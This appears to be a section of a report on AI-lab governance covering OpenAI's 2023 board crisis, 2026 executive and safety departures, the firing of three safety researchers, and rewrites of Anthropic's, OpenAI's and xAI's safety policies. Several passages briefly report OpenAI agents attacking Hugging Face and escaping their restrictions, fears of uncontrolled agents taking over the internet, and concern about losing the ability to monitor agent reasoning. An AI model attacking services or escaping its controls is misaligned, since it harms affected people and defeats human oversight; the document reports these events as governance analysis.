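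Governance also had a limited effect on PitchBook's overall score, where it counted for 20%. Anthropic scored 8.2 overall and OpenAI 4.8. Reducing Anthropic's governance score from 8.0 to 5.5 would lower its overall score only to 7.7. Most of Rolfes's valuation depended on the share of revenue Anthropic could keep after paying for computing.

Proxy advisers, which advise funds on how to vote at shareholder meetings, can make recommendations for Anthropic's first annual meeting as a listed company. ISS, the largest of them, generally recommends voting against directors of newly listed companies that give some shareholders extra votes, unless the extra votes expire within seven years. The founders can elect their three directors whatever ISS recommends. But listed companies must publish the votes for and against each director, so outsiders will be able to subtract the founders' votes and see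 how the other shareholders voted.

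## Departures of executives and safety leaders

Shareholders who dislike a lab's leaders can do little more than sell their shares or cast a symbolic vote. Employees have more power, because a lab is worth little without them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within a week. Most departures have much smaller effects, which depend on what the person knew, what they could stop, and who replaced them.

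### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in 2023: Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned within hours.

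Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later press reports that Altman had led one director to believe, wrongly, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever had also reportedly compiled about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

On Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. In a letter, OpenAI's employees then threatened to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. According to Transformer, 95% of the staff signed, including Sutskever. Many employees were also about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A mass resignation would very likely have ended the sale.

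By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Of the directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft had no say in the company's governance before the crisis but received a non-voting observer seat on the board afterwards, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The share sale went ahead, and Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

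The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no investor could vote against it. It lost because the employees who made the company valuable could leave together for an employer with the money and computers to take them. Microsoft's offer removed the risk of unemployment, and the share sale gave employees a financial reason to want the old management back. Many also admired Altman or were angry that the board would not explain itself, and some probably signed the employees' letter because their colleagues had. Jan Leike, who led much of OpenAI's long-term safety work, apparently did not sign but also called on the board to resign. Because all these motives favoured Altman's return, the episode cannot show how much the money mattered.

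People involved still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal concerned safety. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. It said that the old board had lost trust in Altman, that the dismissal had not resulted from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The full findings remain private, and Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that she and other directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the loss of trust was also a safety issue, because directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

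### What became of OpenAI's earlier safety teams

Many of the people most worried about dangerous AI left OpenAI in the following months. Transformer counted eight by May 2024, including Sutskever, Leike and two researchers whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly leaking information. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said that it struggled to get enough. In the week both leaders resigned, OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. John Schulman, one of the company's co-founders, took over alignment research, the study of how to make models act as people intend. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, which Leike had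 joined in May.

OpenAI closed two more teams in the next two years. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The Mission Alignment team closed early in 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

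OpenAI continued to publish alignment research after each team closed, but closing a team leaves no leader to defend its budget. After the Superalignment team closed, nobody could claim the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

### Who left OpenAI in 2026

Some press lists of the 2026 departures mix people who left with people who changed roles. Financial Express (2026) names 12 leaders who it says announced their exits, including Fidji Simo, whom it describes as moving to a part-time advisory role. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese count from mid-July, lists at least 11 departures since April and puts two role changes, including Brad Lightcap's, in a separate group.

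One person can easily appear twice in reports of executive turnover, as Lightcap did. City AM's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as IPO plans loom* reported in April that he would give up his post as chief operating officer to run special projects. *상장 앞두고 또 떠났다"⋯오픈AI 고위 임원 '줄퇴사', IPO 영향 촉각* (설, 2026) reported that he left OpenAI four months later.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes the change in OpenAI's safety leadership. Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) covers the ethics post and Achiam's departure. 정 (2026), in *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나*, and India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) report the departures of the people who ran OpenAI's data centres. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic, which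 Indian Express summarises in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

| Person and role | Date (2026) | Stated reason | Who took over | Safety or ethics post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | April | Recovery from cancer | Unclear | No | City AM |
| Fidji Simo, head of applications | On leave from April, stepped down in July | Neuroimmune condition | Greg Brockman, for products | No | City AM |
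| Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | 10 July | Merger of safety and research | Saachi Jain, as interim head | Yes | Stan |
| Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | July | No single reason | Unclear | Partly | Free Press Journal |
| Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | July | None given publicly | Nobody | Yes | Free Press Journal |
| Brad Lightcap, special projects | 11 August | To start something new | Unclear; Denise Dresser had taken some of his earlier duties | No | 설 |
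| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | 13 August | Other opportunities | Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz | No | Financial Express |
| Chris Malone, head of data centres | August | None reported | Uday Ruddarraju, Brent Mayo and others | No | 정 |
| David Robinson, safety transparency | Early October | OpenAI not careful enough | Unclear | Yes | Indian Express |
| Sachin Katti, head of computing | 15 November | To start something new | Uday Ruddarraju | No | India TV |

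The labs quickly handed most of the business posts to someone else, but they did so less often with the safety and ethics posts. Of the ten people in the table, only Robinson gave disagreement over safety as his reason for leaving.

### Greg Brockman's larger role

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on a report in The Verge, describes how Brockman, OpenAI's president, gained responsibilities as other executives left. He took over products when Simo went on leave, and a later reorganisation gave him nearly all the commercial work. When Dresser left, Brockman, not Altman, supplied the quotation for the press release. Altman remains chief executive, but Brockman runs the company day to day and reports only to Altman. Since Katti's departure in November, the head of computing has also reported directly to Brockman.

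A safety specialist who wants to delay a model now has fewer people to persuade, because the heads of sales, products and computing all work for Brockman and cannot easily oppose the delay if he agrees to it. If he refuses, the specialist can appeal only to Altman on the commercial side of the company. Brockman resigned in support of Altman in 2023, so he seems unlikely to act as a check on him.

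Parekh, a technology industry commentator, thinks the changes look more like deliberate preparation for a listing than disorder, although he finds so many departures in so short a time unusual. A company with one clear operating manager is easier to explain to investors. But a board also learns from disagreement among executives, as it did from Sarah Friar's reported doubts about the IPO timetable, and it hears less disagreement when one person speaks for most of the business.

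### Whether the turnover is unusual

According to 정, Brockman told CNBC in August that the departures were not very unusual and drew scrutiny only because OpenAI attracts so much attention. He also described himself and Altman as constants at the company, though both were out of the company for several days in November 2023.

Turnover at other large companies provides a baseline for judging his claim. The recruitment firm Korn Ferry found in 2020 that top executives at the 1,000 largest American companies had been in their posts for 4.9 years on average. If executives are equally likely to leave at any time, about one in five leaves each year, or about 8% in five months. OpenAI has no official list of top executives, but if it had 12 in April 2026, this rate would imply about one departure by the end of August. Rouch, Simo, Lightcap and Dresser all left in that period. At the usual rate,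 the chance of four or more departures is about 1% for a group of 12 and about 8% for a group of 20.

Leaving out Rouch and Simo, who were ill, changes the result. Two or more departures from a group of 12 would then happen about a quarter of the time, which supports Brockman. This comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because Korn Ferry's average already includes executives who left through illness. The calculation also treats departures as independent, although one often leads to another. Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas, resigned a week after Dresser, her former boss, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. Outsiders also noticed these five months because so many people left, and choosing a period for that reason makes a cluster look rarer than it is.

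Companies preparing to list often replace managers who have never worked at a public company, so their turnover is probably higher than average. 智东西 calls such changes common before an IPO but considers the number and range of those at OpenAI rare even in Silicon Valley.

Many of those who left had joined only months earlier. Dresser stayed about eight months, and Malone and Voss about five. Lee Sanghyun, head of Asia-Pacific policy, was leaving after six, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Singapore-based Asia-Pacific policy head to leave after 6 months*. At the usual rate, about one new executive in eight would leave within eight months, and OpenAI has hired so many managers that a few early departures are to be expected. But the company had also changed some of these jobs soon after filling them. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports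 that it had divided Malone's work among three executives before he left.

Brockman's reply is therefore reasonable for OpenAI's business side. It is weaker for safety, because the company had lost the leaders of its long-term safety, readiness and ethics work in just over two years and had closed three teams.

### Lost knowledge and lost authority

A departure can deprive a lab of knowledge and of someone with the authority to object to a decision. Robinson's exit mainly deprived OpenAI of knowledge. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. A successor can read it but may not know why its drafters chose one threshold over another, or which compromises they regretted.

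OpenAI lost less knowledge when Heidecke left, because Jain had led safety teams there before, but the change in authority was larger. Jain became only the interim head of safety systems, and the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Stan points out that OpenAI had already placed safety under a research leader once in the previous two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

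Chen's argument has some force, because safety staff who see a model only when it is finished can ask for a delay but cannot change how it was trained. Glaese may also have more influence over senior management than a separate head of safety would. But she is responsible for research progress as well as safety, and progress is easier to measure. As Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests, safety could suffer unless the company is careful about how it rewards her. OpenAI kept a separate head of preparedness, who deals with severe risks, so it did not put every safety role under research.

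Nobody of equal rank replaced Bakalar, OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. The company says several teams do ethics work as part of developing its models. Accounts of her job mention research and advice but no power to stop a release, so OpenAI probably lost someone who asked awkward questions rather than someone with a veto. Achiam had already lost his team when he gave up his post as chief futurist, so his authority had shrunk months before he left.

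OpenAI has also gained a senior safety specialist. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known figures in alignment, recently joined its board, according to Globes. A director can question Altman directly and vote on whether he remains chief executive, which no head of safety could do. But Christiano cannot attend every meeting at which engineers decide how long to test a model, and he depends on staff to tell him what happens there.

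OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 and shelved a model, although losing safety specialists might be expected to make a company less cautious. It took these steps after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and escaped their restrictions again, so the incidents may have outweighed the effect of the departures. The attack began on 11 July, the day after news of Heidecke's exit, too soon for his absence to have caused it.

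### Resignation as a public warning

People without senior posts can also warn the public. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that AI companies should learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and made a similar complaint about its culture. Bonta is one of the two officials who accepted the company's undertakings in 2025. His claims are allegations, but unlike a former employee, he can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over internal records.

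Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public resignations work because labs fear losing the staff they need and finding it harder to hire replacements. The events of November 2023 suggest that labs do depend on their staff, but nearly all the staff acted together then, and a lab can easily absorb a single resignation. Robinson called his own announcement something of a cliché, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Each further warning may attract less attention, although a series of warnings from people who knew the company well is stronger evidence than one.

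The most senior people to leave have said the least. Heidecke and Achiam did not criticise OpenAI's safety work when they left, and Bakalar made no public statement. They may have had no serious complaint, but they may also have had more shares and professional relationships to lose than junior colleagues did, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

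Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

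The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that a manager told him orally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He believed he was really fired for warning for months about OpenAI losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. In a joint letter, covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that directors and senior executives had known about their contacts with outsiders. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

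OpenAI replied that its decision to fire the three researchers had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns, and that it had found a breach of trust beyond anything the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, which praises the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was. Employers have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but outsiders cannot judge this one without them.

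The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside experts, even if OpenAI was right about these three. Staff who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure which conversations could get them dismissed. A clear written rule about what employees may share with evaluators would reduce that uncertainty. Johnson, Schwab and Koval's findings on retaliatory dismissal give some reason to think this matters for safety.

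Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR, but instead OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other independent assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An employee can therefore warn the assessors fairly easily, but the public may not learn of the warning.

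### xAI's and Anthropic's founders

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 other founders. Six of them had left by February 2026, when Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within about a day of each other. At the end of March, the press reported that the last of the 11 had left. Igor Babuschkin left to invest in AI safety research and start-ups, and Greg Yang stepped back because of Lyme disease. Musk linked some of the February exits to a reorganisation.

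Musk already held enough votes to control xAI, so the departures did not affect his control. But the company lost people who had known it from the start and whose technical judgement he had once trusted. A new manager whom Musk hired and can dismiss may find it harder to tell him that a model is not ready.

All seven of Anthropic's founders remain at the company. Its charter gives them a reason to stay, since only continuing founders vote inside Founder LLC. A founder who disagreed with the others about safety would lose that vote by resigning, and would probably do better to argue from inside. Outsiders might therefore not hear of a serious disagreement among the founders until it was over. The lack of departures shows that Anthropic's leadership has been stable, but it is poor evidence that its leaders agree.

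Anthropic employees who were not founders have also resigned publicly. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and wrote in an open letter that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He warned that such systems could escape control and threaten humanity.

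Coxon was not an executive, so his departure removed no formal check on Anthropic's decisions and served mainly as a warning. Days later Dario Amodei published his call for Anthropic and its competitors to slow down together, but there is no evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted it. Both men thought the race was dangerous, but Coxon decided to leave it while Amodei continued to build models.

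### Why people leave, stay or keep quiet

Most of the departures are weak evidence about safety because people had other reasons to go. Rouch and Simo were ill. According to 智东西, Peter Hoeschele and two colleagues who had worked on the Stargate data centres moved to Meta. Lightcap and Katti left to start something new. However, a stated reason may be incomplete, since an executive who falls out with a chief executive has little to gain by saying so.

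Unvested shares complicate the evidence further. AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or share units that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. If an Anthropic researcher had been granted 20,000 shares and half had vested, resigning would cost the researcher $830,000 at the issue price of $83. Criticising the company publicly would cost far less, because one researcher's remarks are unlikely to move the share price much. Unvested shares therefore discourage resignation more than public criticism, provided that the criticism does not lead to dismissal.

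The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped requiring new employees to stay six months before any of their shares vested. The change may have made it financially easier for dissatisfied staff to resign, and may partly explain why some recent recruits left so soon.

Until 2024 OpenAI used shares to restrict what former employees could say. Vox reported in May of that year that people who left had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, said he gave up his equity to remain free to criticise it. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the provision and released most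 former employees from the agreement. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained clauses against criticism, and said it would stop using them and let former employees speak.

Silence from people who left before mid-2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were content. Silence from those who left later is somewhat stronger evidence, but former employees must still protect confidential information, and many hope to work in the industry again.

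A listing should help people who disagree with their company, because they no longer need its permission to sell their shares. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, and OpenAI once reserved the right to exclude former employees from such sales. It promised equal treatment in 2024 after CNBC reported on the practice. Anthropic's former employees can now sell on Nasdaq once their lock-up ends. The terms let them sell in the same first window as current staff, so resigning before the IPO did not make them wait longer.

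Coxon left more than two months before that window opened. NDTV reported in September that he left before his equity vested, but he seems to have kept some, because Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, in the week of the IPO, that Coxon had pledged to donate it. The pledge protects him from the charge that he profits from a company he calls dangerous and makes a financial motive for his warning less likely, but it does not make the warning more accurate.

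The next large release of Anthropic's shares, on 15 December, will make resignations harder to interpret. Employees who become rich may leave because they no longer need the job, and some who stayed only for the money may finally say what they think. If safety staff leave at a higher rate than engineers with similar holdings, money alone would not explain the difference.

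## Changes to written safety policies

Safety commitments can weaken when the specialists who would insist on them leave, or when a lab rewrites them. OpenAI gave itself more freedom under its safety policy in April 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Each company made its change about two weeks after announcing what was then its largest funding round. The timing suggests that funding may have played a part, but both companies justified the changes by pointing to competitors.

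### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures cannot keep up.

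Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, committed the company to stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Until Anthropic had the required security in place, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability, and it would pause any training run that reached that level. If it could not make a model safe enough even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

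This version also contained exceptions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as the full safeguards, so Anthropic expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely. A footnote let the company lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore always conditional, although many readers understood it as a promise to stop regardless of what competitors did.

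### The new condition about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. The table compares its main clauses with those of version 2.2.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training before the required security is ready | Pause | Delay only in two situations, which depend on competitors |
| A model in use that Anthropic cannot make safe enough | Withdraw it or delete its weights | No matching promise |
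| Protection against theft by states, for models that greatly speed up AI research | Required as a minimum | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic plans research projects on security |
| Who decides whether to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, but the board and the trust must also approve in some cases |
| Published assessment | Summaries when a model comes out | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
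| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the danger, Anthropic must match their level of safety before going ahead.

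Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors are each a few months from a highly capable model, and that only one of the competitors is careful. Neither of Anthropic's promises would then require it to delay, because it has no significant lead and not every competitor is careful. If the careless competitor dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one.

The rewrite also reversed the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless a competitor had acted dangerously or was about to. It now has to delay only if it has good evidence about how advanced or how careful its competitors are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this evidence, and in those cases the policy no longer requires a pause.

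Both promises apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The old pause commitment also covered models that help people make weapons. For those models, Anthropic now promises to keep or improve its existing protections, but it no longer promises to stop training if those protections prove inadequate.

### Roadmaps, risk reports and a veto for the trust

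Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. One goal was to build an internal system that could get around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The plan was for Anthropic to assess the result itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it achieved the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

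The new risk reports are more informative than the old summaries. Anthropic must use them to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its dangers, and to say when a model poses a serious risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

The reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. This was easy to check while the company was private. The shares join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and anyone with savings in a fund that tracks the index will then own a small part of Anthropic, so the company may need to define the minimum stake that counts as a financial interest.

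The most important addition requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make its own risk comparatively small. The trustees, who normally have no authority over individual releases, could therefore block a decision based on that argument. But this power comes from the policy, not the company's charter, and the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

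### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused development while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Whether that is right depends partly on how competitors would respond to a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread because AI companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If he is right, some competitors might copy a pause, or a weaker promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz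 adds that Anthropic's effort to lead the industry encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety.

Critics of the February rewrite argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on competitors, it could have said so prominently from the start. Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, describe their initial reaction as "rather negative", but stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already used.

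Anthropic had also found the old thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A policy based on thresholds works badly if nobody can tell when a model has crossed one. A less generous interpretation is that Anthropic relaxed its rules just as they were about to become expensive to follow. But the employee who led the rewrite said publicly that they had pushed for it for about a year, which suggests that the idea long predated both the February test results and that month's funding round.

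### What changed after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. This clarified Anthropic's intentions but did not oblige it to pause. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust the right to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

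Two changes in July weakened Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 requires the company to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive redacted copies. Anthropic said it was growing and some information was too sensitive to share widely. But the policy relies on employees to object if a public report hides something important, and fewer of them can now do so. A company preparing to list also has reason to limit who knows facts that could move its share price, although Anthropic did not mention this.

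The July version also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic will not consider this threshold crossed if AI tools make research much faster but other difficulties slow it down by the same amount, so that overall progress stays constant. Its reasons are that this balance may continue and that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The promises to delay apply only above the threshold, so the change makes Anthropic less likely to have to keep them.

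### OpenAI's and xAI's policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

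OpenAI's clause gives it less freedom than version 3.0 gives Anthropic. The clause applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic can decline to delay if a competitor might soon have one. OpenAI's clause resembles the earlier footnote in Anthropic's old policy. The same OpenAI revision also loosened the framework by no longer tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

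Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack explains this decision much better than financial motives do, since it exposed dangers that the existing rules had failed to prevent. The new rules will still have to comply with OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general, which let its safety committee stop a release even if the rules allow it.

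xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, about three months later than it had promised. The framework sets unusually precise limits. Grok should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons, for example, and should be dishonest in less than half of the cases in a test called MASK. Outsiders can easily check limits like these, but a model that lies 40% of the time would pass. xAI set them ten months before SpaceX listed, so the listing cannot explain why they are so lenient. Musk's control of the company and the pressure to catch up with competitors are more likely reasons.

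### Slowing down alone or together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that the whole industry should slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of uncontrolled agents could do. He feared that such a group could take over the internet within six to 12 months. By pacing, he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training.

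The table lists the steps in that essay and one he announced on 30 November, which Scripps News described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Each company | Begun at Anthropic; OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors |
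| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies and governments in democratic countries | A voluntary accord on controls and audits |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | A US–China hotline for AI incidents |
| A 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic | Announced |

Of the steps in the September essay, Anthropic promised to take only the first alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while lawmakers caught up. Setting standards this way carries a legal risk, as shown when customers sued four labs that month over an alleged agreement to slow down.

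Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the same distinction, so the 14-day wait and the six-week training delay went further than either the essay or the prospectus had promised. The wait gives Anthropic time to test a model before using it to help build the next one, but it doesn't limit what the model may do afterwards.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between Amodei's warning and his company's preparations for an IPO. A call for everyone to slow down does Anthropic little harm if nobody agrees, and if everybody does, it could reduce spending without the company losing its position. The attack on Hugging Face is still enough to explain the essay's timing. The November steps did require a sacrifice, and Amodei called the delays costly. Nolan notes that Amodei announced them while Anthropic faced growing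 criticism from the AI safety community, so the company may also have wanted to keep the goodwill of people it hopes to hire.

Sam Altman quickly made the same promise about evaluators. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes him as saying "employee-like access is a great idea, and we will do the same." Musk made no pledge for xAI, though he wrote that Amodei was right.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the promise in part. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz applies his criticism of OpenAI's terms to Anthropic as well. He thinks both labs give evaluators less access than employees have, largely to protect their intellectual property. A stock market listing adds a complication, because evaluators may learn things that investors do not know. The company can forbid evaluators to trade its shares, so this is a poor reason to keep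 them out.

### What makes a written policy binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Previously, a lab could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law written for AI. Developers that make a significant change to their framework must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

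SB 53 also protects employees who assess these risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it applies even if nobody has misled investors, and it covers private labs too.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide most of what goes in it. A lab may still drop a promise if it announces the change. Anthropic keeps a separate document for the law, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and says its main policy does not address every legal requirement. It could therefore remove a promise from the main policy without changing the document that California can enforce. Mowshowitz sees the separate documents as a sign that a lab will write one for the law and another that it takes seriously.

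New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases. Illinois has passed a law on audits. An outside audit can show whether a company follows its framework, which is hard to tell from the company's own reports.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They cannot remove this duty by editing their own policies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The lab in the earlier worked example stood to lose $1.2 billion by waiting four weeks, so a fine of that size could change its decision.

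The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no such penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor would give companies an outside check where they have none. But auditors mainly check whether a company does what it promised, so a company with vague promises can pass easily. At SpaceX, any committee would also be made up of directors chosen by Musk's votes.

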